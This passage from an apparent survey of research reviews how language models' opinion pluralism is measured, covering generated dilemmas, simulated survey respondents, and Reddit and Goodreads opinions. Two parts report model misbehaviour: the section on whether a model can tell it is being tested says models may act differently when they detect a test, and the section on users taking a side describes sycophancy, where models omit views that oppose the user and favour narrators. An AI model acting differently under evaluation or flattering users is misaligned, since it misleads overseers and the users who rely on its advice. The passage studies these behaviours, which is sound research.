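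Chiu and colleagues compared their dilemmas with 30 disputed Reddit posts. They used a computer to find the three dilemmas most similar to each post, and judged about half of the 90 pairs to be similar. This was a loose standard, since a pair had to meet only one of four criteria. One post came from a father of two small children whose wife wanted him to give up his fortnightly game of Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers counted it as similar to a dilemma about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected. The topic is the same, but the dilemma includes no children and no offer to play only once a month. The comparison supports the claim that the dilemmas cover subjects people argue about, but it doesn't show that people would judge them the same way as the real cases.

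The CLASH cases are much longer. To test whether the length mattered, Lee and colleagues gave six models a summary of each case instead. On average, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, depending on the question. The differences were statistically significant but too small to show that detail matters much to this test, probably because the character's description determines the answer almost by itself. The experiment didn't test whether the details would change people's own judgments of these cases.

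A generated collection contains only the conflicts that its model generates. When Chiu and colleagues sorted the values in DailyDilemmas by Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness made up more than half. Values related to purity were scarce, and GPT-4 had produced more conflicts about self-expression and security than about religion and tradition. The researchers adjusted the scores for these uneven counts, but this could not add conflicts missing from the collection. A model tested on the collection may therefore seem to handle disagreement well because the test leaves out the disagreements that another community would consider most important.

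### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Some language models can detect that they are probably being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with a real user. Invented scenarios provide plenty of clues. The format can be one, such as a two-line story with two labelled options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The content can be another, since hardly any real user would ask whether to accelerate into a pedestrian.

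The evidence on opinion questions is limited. Törnberg and Schimmel found that, when prompted, models can guess that a researcher is asking a set of poll questions. Their results don't show that models do this unprompted or that it changes their opinions. Scherrer, Chiu, Lee and their colleagues designed their scenario tests for other purposes, so their results can't settle either point for invented dilemmas.

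Researchers could also use paired scenarios here, asking a model for free-text advice on the same dilemma twice. One version would be worded like an exam question and the other like a rambling message from a worried user, with the same facts in both. If the advice differed consistently, the model's answers to exam-style scenarios would be a poor guide to the advice users get. This wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test, because it might be reacting to the style itself.

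### Material converted from other sources

Some researchers convert existing surveys or arguments into the form they need. How much of the original opinion remains depends on how much they rewrite.

For *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to pick out health-related items from existing survey and moral datasets, and did little rewriting. The dataset has 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions according to the abstract, but 13,601 and 5,245 according to the paper's detailed count. People checked a tenth of the dataset and judged 80% of that sample to be about health.

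The poll questions in VITAL keep their original national answers, so researchers can still compare a model with a real population. The dataset has 1,857 items for this comparison, but probably far fewer different questions. Wu and colleagues, who used VITAL in 2026, describe it as 1,676 country-question pairs, so a question asked in ten countries counts ten times.

The short situations keep much less. One reads "Abstain from vaccination" and comes with three values: health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. To measure Overton pluralism, Shetty and colleagues had another model judge what share of the listed values a model's reply covered. The best of eight small or older models covered about 41%. Covering values differs from covering the viewpoints people hold, because a reply could mention autonomy without giving any argument that a person who refuses vaccines would recognise as their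 own.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the population in sex, age and education. They gave a model each person's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions, and had it write a request for advice and two replies, one that fitted the answers and one that took a contrasting stance. This produced about 500,000 sets of three texts, called preference triplets. They are meant for training models, but the method could also produce test questions.

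The researchers left out 18 of the survey's 59 groups of questions because they concerned facts or habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. For the rest, they checked whether the generated replies preserved national differences. A simple program that picked each person's country from five options was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. Some of the 78% could come from the generating model's assumptions about people with a given profile. Using the difference between each person's two replies reduces this problem, because details that appear in both largely cancel out.

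People within a country also differed from one another about as much after the conversion as before it. But this comparison covers only the overall pattern of distances between people, which could stay the same even if individuals swapped positions. The conversion may also lose the strength of an opinion, since a triplet records only which of two replies fits better.

A comparison using India gives the best evidence that the real answers contribute something. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model on their own survey-based data and, for comparison, on the same number of examples generated from invented personas. The survey-based data brought the model 18.1% closer to India's scores in a separate study of national cultures, while the invented personas brought it only 7.0% closer. But models trained for five countries differed from each other much less than the countries do, keeping only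 about 18% of the variation between the countries' scores.

*PERSPECTRA* took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo and matched each with a Reddit comment close in meaning. GPT-4o then expanded each opinion into five different versions of about 100 words in the style of Reddit. For example, "DC has better characters", an opinion about comic books, became a paragraph on how Batman and Superman can carry a story without a team. In a sample of 100, human raters gave the expansions 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinion and 4.42 for naturalness. The Reddit comments scored only 3.31 for relevance to the topic, so they probably contributed more to the style than to the content.

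The expansions keep an opinion's main point and the side it takes, but not who held it or how many people agreed. They also blur the distinctions between opinions. One opinion on Kialo is that online video games are more enjoyable than board games because they have additional features. The expanded version mentions rich storylines and convenience, which overlap with two other opinions on Kialo's list, about better stories and not having to leave your room.

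This affects the finding that models overestimate how many opinions a text contains. If an expansion introduces a second argument, a model that counts it is marked wrong even though its count is arguably correct. People gave the expected number only 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the best model, and their average error was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's. They were much better at matching an expanded argument to the opinion it came from, getting 91% right.

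## Simulated respondents in place of people

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model answer the questions instead. They describe a person, such as a 58-year-old married woman from Ohio who finished high school and votes Republican, and prompt the model to answer as that person would. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of these descriptions, called personas, and pool the answers as though they came from a poll. The steering tests described earlier still compared the model's answers with those of real people. When researchers use the pooled answers as the reference for another model, the test no longer contains anyone's recorded opinion.

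### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called "silicon sampling", in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the recorded traits of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US survey, into short backstories and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue from them. The simulated vote shares were close to the survey's, but the fit was poor for independents. They thought the method could be useful for pilot studies and reported spending $29 on simulated answers.

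Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) raised the main objections soon afterwards in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They gave ChatGPT the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents and asked it to answer as each person 30 times, rating groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a loose test because people's feelings about these groups vary a lot. The simulated ratings varied much less than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups. Simulated partisans were also more hostile to the other party than real partisans were.

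Both errors matter to a researcher planning a study. A researcher testing whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012 would estimate from the simulated data that 33 partisans are enough for a near-certain result. The estimate from the human data is almost ten times as high. Bisbee and colleagues also ran one prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model, and the ratings became less extreme. Anyone using the July answers as a reference would have concluded that public opinion had become less extreme too.

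### Accurate averages and missing disagreement

A simulated sample can get the average exactly right and still lose most of the disagreement. In this invented example, 100 people and 100 simulated respondents rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Simulated respondents | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

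The averages are identical, but the variance is 2.6 for people and 0.2 for the simulated respondents. The total variation distance is 0.6. Sixty of the people have strong views, but none of the simulated respondents do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found this kind of compression towards the centre in workplace questionnaires and warns that comparisons based on correlations don't reveal it.

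Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

Opinions in a population vary partly because groups, such as young Swedish atheists and elderly Polish Catholics, typically give different answers, and partly because people within each group disagree. A model that always gives the typical answer for a profile gets the population's average right but reproduces none of the disagreement within groups.

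Answers usually vary much more among people who share a profile than between profiles. Suchecki and Florès built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The persona details accounted for only 19% of the variance in people's answers. A model that always gave the average answer for each profile would therefore show about a fifth of the human variance.

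The two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, also exaggerated the differences between profiles. The persona accounted for variance equal to 62% of the total human variance with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only at 0.28 with the answer of the person it was meant to simulate. Running the same persona again added little variation, only 12% of the variation among people that the persona left unexplained.

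The two errors can partly cancel out in the total variance. By Suchecki and Florès's figures, Gemini's total variance was roughly nine-tenths of the human total, but too much of it lay between profiles and too little within them. A researcher who checked only the overall spread would miss, for example, the lack of simulated Republicans who want stricter gun laws.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, also found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Smith's accompanying overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and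 also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis. These weaknesses are serious because simulating small groups is one of the method's main selling points.

### Eleven tests of nine models

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 20 sources of human data. Most of the authors work for a company called Artificial Societies. The benchmark's 11 tests include how answers are distributed, whether they stay the same when a question is repeated, and whether an experiment changes the models' answers in the same way as people's.

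All nine models left out answer options that people used. On an 11-point question about immigration, for instance, people used every point from 0 to 10, while the OpenAI model used only 6 to 10. A reference built from this model would contain no answers at or below the midpoint.

Most of the models were also too consistent. People gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, but Google's Gemma did so 99% of the time. When researchers reworded questions about values, people's answers matched about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models never changed theirs. This consistency, though desirable in an assistant, is an error in a simulated poll, because some of the variation in a real poll comes from people who would answer differently next week.

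No model was best on every test. Alibaba's Qwen came closest to people's answers on one personality questionnaire, with an average total variation distance of 0.38. On another, it agreed with opposite statements about the same person 24% of the time, compared with about 8% for people. A ranking based on one test may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same simulated sample would work for another use.

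More detailed personas helped only some models. For 430 people, the researchers added summaries of what each person had written about themselves to the basic demographic facts. This reduced the error by about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the OpenAI and Gemini models. Adding earlier survey answers as well reduced Gemini's error by 0.04 to 0.05. It seemed to increase Mistral's error slightly, though unanswered questions and chance could explain that.

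### Choices between policies in three countries

Polls of single questions can't show whether the members of a simulated public differ in overall outlook. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) studied this in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, using choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made between pairs of policy proposals. They gave open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, along with 20 of the pairs that person had seen.

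The researchers then used the choices to map people and proposals in two dimensions, where people with similar preferences tend to be close together and a wider spread means more varied preferences. They made a separate map from the simulated choices and aligned the two using the proposals. The variance of the simulated public was only 0.4–6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 8.6–10.5% in France and 2.5–4.3% in Brazil. The simulated public was less spread out than the real one in all 270 repeated fits, so the result didn't depend on the mapping program's starting point.

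The models were also poor at predicting individual choices. In the main Chilean comparison, they picked the same proposal as the person 51–57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a smaller set of choices held back for testing, picking the more popular proposal overall was right 68% of the time.

The simulated choices proved unstable in two checks. Swapping which proposal appeared as A and which as B changed 12–31% of the choices. The original prompts had given the left–right scale only as a number. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labeled its ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" for one Qwen model, 20–28% of that model's choices changed.

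In Chile, the labels in the prompt made the simulated public look more politically realistic but also made it less diverse. Before the change, the differences between the model's left-wing and right-wing respondents correlated at −0.44 with the differences between real ones, so the model partly reversed the divide. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.41. But the simulated Chileans' variance fell from 6.2% of the human figure to 1.6%, and agreement with individual people rose by only about four percentage points when averaged over both orders.

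Part of the compression comes from the design. Two Chileans of the same age, sex and political position get identical personas, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer identically for both whenever they see the same pair. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge this, but they can't calculate how much of the compression it explains because people mostly saw different pairs. The lack of detail in the personas is probably not the whole explanation, since Suchecki and Florès included people's personal values and still lost most of the variation within profiles.

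### Generated cases and generated raters

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated respondents to measure how ambiguous a written policy is. It defines ambiguity as disagreement about how the policy applies to particular cases. A university's promise of a "welcoming" environment is more ambiguous in this sense than a ban on physical violence if readers disagree about more of the incidents the promise might cover. People can supply the cases and judgments, but in the automated version, models generate both.

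GPT-5 writes the cases. It receives two policies at a time and tries to invent incidents that comply with one and violate the other, since these are likely to expose differences in interpretation. Simulated raters, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answer two questions about each policy and case: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and then no gets a value of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. If the rater answers no to both, because the policy doesn't address the case, the value is 0.5. With x̄ as the average over all raters, the disagreement on a case is

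d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The value of d is 0 when every rater gives the same clear verdict and 1 when the average rating, x̄, is 0.5. The policy's score is the average of d over all the cases. If 24 of 30 raters consider a case permitted and six consider it prohibited, x̄ is 0.8 and d is 0.64. If only one considers it prohibited, d is 0.13. Raters who agree too much would therefore make a vague policy look clear.

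Dong and colleagues first told a model to adopt an identity and give a verdict, but the answers varied little. To get more variation, they had GPT-5 generate raters' identities in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. The model also wrote a short paragraph about each rater's values and concerns on the topic before judging any cases. They added this paragraph to the prompt to give the rater a more definite point of view.

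The remedy is sensible, but more disagreement among simulated raters is an improvement only where people also disagree. To check this, the researchers wrote 20 policies on campus speech and had 30 US adults judge each one, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the people's. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did much worse. The comparison used real campus controversies, so it moderately supports the simulated raters but does not test the generated cases.

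In a second test, the method correctly separated policies designed to divide the raters from policies designed to unite them. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had also designed the raters' outlooks to produce that result. Using opposed pairs also limits how the method can be reused, because they don't show how common each outlook is. Equal numbers of administrators and activists may be fine for ranking policies by ambiguity, but they would be a poor estimate of opinion on a campus.

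The researchers then applied the measure to public online discussions and found no sign that ambiguous proposals attract more support from opposing camps. But an imprecise measure could easily miss such an effect. If the measure tracks human disagreement no better in these discussions than it did for campus speech, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.14.

### Models compared with models

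A simulated reference is most misleading when the model that produced it has the same faults as the models under test. Take the invented proposal on which 60 of 100 people had strong views and none of the simulated respondents did. Model A always answers 3, and Model B answers in exactly the same proportions as the people:

| | Distance from simulated respondents | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
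| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0 |

Model A scores much better than Model B against the simulated reference, although it represents only the 20 people who chose the midpoint. Model B does worse because it represents everyone, including the people missing from the reference.

Here the error in the reference helps Model A and hurts Model B, so it distorts their ranking. People often defend a flawed reference as good enough for ranking models. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which uses model-written answers to engineering problems, argues that systematic errors in those answers affect all models equally and so don't distort the rankings. That may be roughly true if the tested models don't share the errors.

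Different models are likely to make the same errors about opinions. All nine models in the Artificial Societies Benchmark left out answers that people gave, and all three model families in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study compressed people's preferences. Taking the reference from a different company's model is therefore not enough to avoid shared errors. Chidichimo and colleagues scored predictions against people's real answers, but they note a milder version of the problem in their own work. An OpenAI model wrote the detailed profiles and an Anthropic model checked them, which may have favoured those companies' models.

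Generating more respondents doesn't solve the problem of missing views either. In the campus speech test, Dong and colleagues found that ten cases and ten simulated raters gave nearly the same ranking as the full set of 20 cases and 30 raters. They describe this kind of result as stability within the generated pool. A ranking can be perfectly stable even if a view is missing from the pool, and researchers can find that gap only by asking people. For the same reason, an automated judge is less of a worry when it has been checked against human ratings, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did.

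### Where simulation is useful

The practical case for simulation is strong. The survey company Verasight says in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts. A model can answer thousands of questions in minutes, and simulation is getting faster. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that a quicker way of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4 was at least as good as a slower one, though both differed meaningfully from human samples.

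The most convincing use of simulated respondents is in pilot studies. A simulated respondent that misreads a question may alert the researcher to unclear wording, and real people will answer the final version anyway. Suchecki and Florès support using simulation to try out questionnaires, explore the likely direction of a result and compare broad groups, but not to study differences within a group. Even in pilots, though, Bisbee and colleagues' example suggests that simulated data are a poor guide to how many people a study needs.

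Even a few interviews can show what a population thinks better than a simulation can. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six models with World Values Survey data from four countries and found that the average answer of 16 people was closer to the population average than the simulated average was in over 86% of cases.

Researchers can also combine the two sources. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, now emphasise validating a model's output before drawing conclusions about people. Statistical calibration, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains, goes further and uses a human sample to correct the model's error:

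corrected estimate = simulated average for the population + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and 70% of them support a proposal. The researcher interviews 200 people drawn at random from the same population, and 58% support it. The model's simulated answers for those 200 people show 68% support, so it overestimates support by 10 points. Subtracting this from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This correction works even if the model is badly biased, because the interviews measure the bias. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) says the human responses have to "remain the source of validity".

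The better the model predicts individuals' answers, the fewer people the researcher needs to interview. With the best possible weighting and unlimited simulated answers, the share of interviews saved is the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the interviews, while the 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini would save about 8%.

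*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that about 100 human responses can bring the bias of an estimate to within 5%. That is useful, but 100 randomly chosen people alone would give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points on an evenly split question. The paper also notes that the correction makes only the final estimate valid, not the simulated answers behind it. A researcher could use the method to correct an estimate of the share of people who choose each option in a poll, but not to recover an argument that neither the model nor anyone in the human sample made.

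## Forum threads and reviews as a record of opinion

People volunteer arguments in forum threads, comment sections and reviews, including some that no pollster listed or model generated. They usually give reasons for their opinions. But this material has no answer options, sample design or fixed unit of analysis, since one comment may contain three opinions and another none. Researchers have to convert it into a reference set of human opinions before they can score a model against it.

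### From a thread to a reference

In this invented thread, someone has asked a flatmate to stop cooking fish on weekdays because the smell gets into their clothes, and wants to know whether that was wrong. Eight people reply. Readers can vote each comment up or down, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes.

| | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not wrong. You live there too, so it's fair to ask. | 120 |
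| 2 | You're wrong. She pays rent and can cook what she likes. | 45 |
| 3 | Asking was fine, but you should have offered to buy an extractor fan. | 60 |
| 4 | Just open a window. | 8 |
| 5 | Fish may be what she grew up on. A ban could feel like an insult to her family. | 30 |
| 6 | It's her kitchen as much as yours, so you were wrong. | 15 |
| 7 | You did nothing wrong, but keep your wardrobe shut. | 5 |
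| 8 | My cat would love your flat. | 2 |

To collect threads, a researcher has to choose the forum, the date range and the minimum number of replies, and decide whether to include replies to other replies, which often drift into side arguments.

Researchers then split the comments into single opinions, usually with a language model. Comment 3 contains two opinions, that it was fine to ask and that the poster should have offered a practical fix. Comment 7 also contains two, and comment 8 contains none, so the eight comments yield nine opinions.

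The researcher then groups opinions that mean the same thing and adds up their support:

| Viewpoint | Comments | Times expressed | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was fair to ask | 1, 3, 7 | 3 | 185 |
| There are ways to deal with the smell | 3, 4, 7 | 3 | 73 |
| The flatmate may cook what she likes | 2, 6 | 2 | 60 |
| A ban could insult her background | 5 | 1 | 30 |

The first two viewpoints are equally common by count, but the first has two and a half times the votes. Comment 3's 60 points count twice, once for each of its opinions, though readers may have liked only its suggestion about the fan. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that engagement does not necessarily mean endorsement.

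Finally, the researcher matches the model's answer to the groups. Suppose a chatbot replies that it was reasonable to ask, that a fan might solve the problem, and that the lease may have a rule about cooking smells. The reply includes two of the four viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.5. Weighted by votes, its coverage is 258/348, or 0.74. Its validity is 2/3, because nobody in the thread mentioned the lease. The point about the lease is reasonable, though, and a ninth commenter might have made it. A low validity score against a single short thread is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer contains a view nobody holds.

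The researcher can also ignore the reasons and count verdicts, which is much simpler. Comments 1, 3 and 7 clear the poster, comments 2 and 6 don't, and the others give no definite verdict, so 60% of the verdicts are favourable. The researcher can then ask a model for its verdict many times and compare its share of favourable verdicts with that 60%. This gives a distributional test, while the list of viewpoints gives an Overton test.

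There is some evidence that a language model can extract people's beliefs from forum posts. *Recovering belief structures using a language model on a naturalistic dataset* used GPT-4 to process 3,082 posts by 346 users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state a belief and invite others to challenge it. The resulting patterns of belief agreed moderately with people's answers in structured surveys. The forum users and survey respondents were different people, so even perfect extraction might not have produced close agreement.

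### Verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

Verdicts are easy to count on r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum behind the Moral Dilemma Dataset, because commenters include a standard abbreviation, usually NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"). *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* notes that earlier work typically reduced these judgments to one label per dilemma, either the majority's verdict or that of the most upvoted comment. Delphi, an early system trained partly on judgments from this forum, likewise gave one verdict per situation. With a single label, a dilemma that divides commenters 55–45 looks the same as one that divides them 95–5.

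The Moral Dilemma Dataset keeps individual verdicts from the direct replies to 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. It includes only NTA and YTA verdicts, which made up 98.6% of the comments, and excludes those that blamed everyone, blamed no one or asked for more information. Rewriting and filtering the posts left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments. In one dilemma, a 17-year-old hears that four girls are stalking a classmate, tells a friend, and receives threats from the girls after they find out.

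The dataset gives each dilemma a consensus score, the share of judgments on the more popular side, which runs from 0.5 to 1. Each of five bands, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. Ten models, all now out of date, judged each dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people had. The gap is the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" judgments.

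The models matched people well where people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the average gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models. A gap of that size means the model splits about 84–16 if people split evenly. A "council" that pooled verdicts from different models did slightly better, at about 0.30. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these cases.

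A model that always gave the majority answer would show the same pattern. Its gap would be 0.05 on a dilemma that split people 95–5 and 0.45 on one that split them 55–45. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, its average gap would be about 0.25. A model that answered 50–50 every time would also average about 0.25, but its gaps would be largest where people agreed.

The actual average gaps compare poorly with those of these two crude strategies. The gaps were 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models, 0.22 for the council, and 0.29 to 0.34 for the other seven models, including three versions of Claude. On average, an even split would have been closer to the commenters than those seven models were. These results used a sampling temperature of 1. Every model did worse at a temperature of 0, which makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer.

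The researchers also checked whether the gap arose because the forum's users differ from the general public. In one test, they told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender. In another, they told it to answer with an age, gender and political leaning inferred from the other forums a commenter used. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no smaller than those of the OpenAI models without a persona.

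An earlier version of the paper adds that the models usually settled on the verdict "acceptable". It is unclear whether they were more lenient than the commenters, because the earlier version reports 63% of human verdicts in the poster's favour and 27% against, while the published version reverses these figures.

### The values behind the verdicts

The commenters' reasons can also be compared with the models'. The researchers used a model to pick out the moral values expressed in each human and model explanation, which produced 3,783 different phrases, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They grouped these automatically, and five people then revised the groups. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values.

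Nine of the ten values that people and models mentioned most were the same, and autonomy came first for both. But autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. The models' top ten values, out of 60, made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. People cited inclusivity, convenience and communication, among other values, more often than models did.

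Errors in sorting the phrases are unlikely to explain all of this large difference, but some of it may come from the task. The model was told to act as "an impartial moral evaluator" and explain concisely, while the commenters were talking to a stranger on an informal forum. A person asked for a concise, impartial explanation might also fall back on words like "autonomy" and "respect". Researchers would have to give people the same instructions to find out.

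### Prompting with sampled values

The same paper tests a way of making models' judgments more varied. The researchers first count how often people cite each of the 60 values, which gives an overall distribution G₀. For each topic, such as family or work, they then fit a distribution

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀)

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. The larger the number α, the closer the topic's shares, Gₜ, tend to stay to the overall shares, G₀. The researchers draw one short profile from Gₜ for each human judgment, for example autonomy 0.5, honesty 0.3 and loyalty 0.2, and tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone. A dilemma with 32 human judgments therefore gets 32 profiles and 32 model verdicts.

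The profiles reduced the average gap from the council's 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 in the most divided dilemmas. The method did not guarantee this improvement, because a profile doesn't contain the commenters' verdict, and a model could have kept its original verdict and justified it with different values.

Still, the 5-point figure looks too good, because the noise floor for evenly split dilemmas is about 10 points. The average of 8 also depends on the choice of α, since the other four values the researchers tried on these dilemmas gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points. The best guide to how well the method works is probably their test on 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

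Profiles built from a psychological theory with only six broad moral categories, such as care and fairness, brought no improvement. So varying the prompt alone is not enough, and the more detailed list of values seems to matter.

The method also reduced the top ten values' share of the models' mentions from 81.6% to 51.3%. This is less impressive, because a model told to judge by a particular value, such as loyalty, will naturally mention it.

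Someone who asks for advice reads one reply rather than 32, so the researchers also combined several profiles into a single explanation meant to reflect the range of reasonable views. They had 100 people compare it with an ordinary explanation on five dilemmas each. On a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, people rated the combined explanation 4.46 and the ordinary one 4.11. They preferred the combined explanation overall in 51.6% of comparisons. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, but with about 500 comparisons, a result that close to 50% could easily be due to chance.

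### Coverage of Reddit discussions

Counting verdicts doesn't tell us whether a model would mention the flatmate's background, so Mundada and colleagues extracted viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads in r/AmITheAsshole, r/AskEconomics and r/AskPolitics. They call the collection WildSCOPE and the scoring method PluralEval.

PluralEval follows the same steps as the fish example. A model splits the comments into single opinions, groups them and summarises each group. A group's popularity is the sum of its opinions' vote scores. An LLM judge then decides which groups' opinions appear in the reply of the model being tested. The scores are coverage (called recall in the paper), validity (called precision) and a combination of the two.

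Coverage depends on how well this grouping merges paraphrases. In 65.5% of comparisons, human raters preferred PluralEval's groups to those of an existing clustering method that also used a language model. That supports the choice of method, but it doesn't measure how many duplicates remain.

The model being tested is asked to list several possible opinions on the situation, for example ten, in one reply. Mundada and colleagues defend this as realistic, since someone may well want to know how others would see their behaviour. But a model that can list ten opinions on request may still give only one when a user asks for advice. Coverage in this test is therefore better evidence of the views a model can produce than of those it normally presents, and Overton pluralism depends on the latter.

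One of the paper's reviewers objected that nobody had shown that people find higher-scoring replies more pluralistic. The authors answered that a rater would have to know all the viewpoints in the crowd to judge this. That is true of a rater who judges overall coverage, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each participant only whether a reply represented their own view. Researchers who use old threads can't easily do the same, because they would have to find the commenters.

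### When the user takes a side

WildSCOPE's main finding concerns sycophancy. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage was lower in replies to users who had stated a belief than in replies to a neutral request. In the flat-sharing case, the user might add, "I think I was right to ask." The researchers compared only threads with enough contradictory viewpoints, since a thread in which everyone agrees has no opposing view for a reply to omit.

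The loss was one-sided, because the models left out views that opposed the user's. If three new versions of "it was fair to ask" replace views such as "she may cook what she likes", the list still has ten opinions, and the user may take it for the full range. This change is hard to defend as helpful tailoring, because the user asked what other people might think, which doesn't depend on the user's own opinion.

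The researchers also tested whether models can predict which views are popular. In one task, a model ranked a thread's viewpoints by predicted votes. In another, it was given two viewpoints and had to pick the more popular one. Each pair contained the thread's most popular viewpoint and a randomly chosen less popular one. The average difference between the two ranged from about 65 votes in AskEconomics to 144 in AskPolitics.

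After a reviewer asked whether tiny differences in votes could have affected the result, Mundada and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-4.1 on r/AmITheAsshole. This time they chose both viewpoints at random and required a difference of at least 10 votes. The model was right 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% after the user had stated a belief. Guessing would be right half the time, so the stated belief removed about 23% of the model's advantage over guessing.

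The effect is moderate, but the evidence is unusually clean because the votes had already been cast, so the user's beliefs couldn't change which viewpoint had more of them. The researchers suspect that alignment training causes the effect, but the experiments don't establish this because they didn't compare models from before and after that training.

A first-person account of a conflict usually favors the person telling it, which can sway a model's verdict even when the user states no opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports a test of this that compared original Reddit posts with neutral descriptions of them written by GPT-4o-mini. With the original posts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human and model verdicts was 0.12 where more than 90% of commenters supported the poster and over 0.35 where more than 90% condemned the poster. With the neutral descriptions, the figures were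 0.12 and 0.14.

A model that only followed the majority would have done equally well in both cases, so the difference suggests that models favoured the narrator. The retelling removed both the first-person framing and the forum's typical style, so the check can't show which mattered more. The main results from the Moral Dilemma Dataset use the retold versions, so they probably understate how often a model would side with someone who tells their own story.

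*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates the narrator's role more directly, with a test that needs no human judgments. It presents the same r/AmITheAsshole conflict twice, once from each side. In the fish case, the model would first get the account of the person who hates the smell, then that of the flatmate who has been told not to cook. A model counts as sycophantic if it clears the narrator both times, and as too critical if it condemns the narrator both times.

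This test is limited because both people can be blameless, and the forum has a verdict for such cases. A few cases in which a model clears both sides therefore prove little. It is more informative to compare how often a model wrongly clears both narrators with how often it wrongly condemns both. Of the models tested, one trained with the paper's proposed method cleared both least often. It condemned both about as often, so its mistakes didn't systematically favour the speaker.

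### Book reviews

Reviews are another kind of volunteered opinion. Many people review the same book, and they disagree about subjects that have little to do with politics or blame. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares reviews written by language models with those on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and discuss books. It uses 100 English-language books with more than 1,500 reviews each, from *Pride and Prejudice* to *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The Goodreads reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so language models can't have written them.

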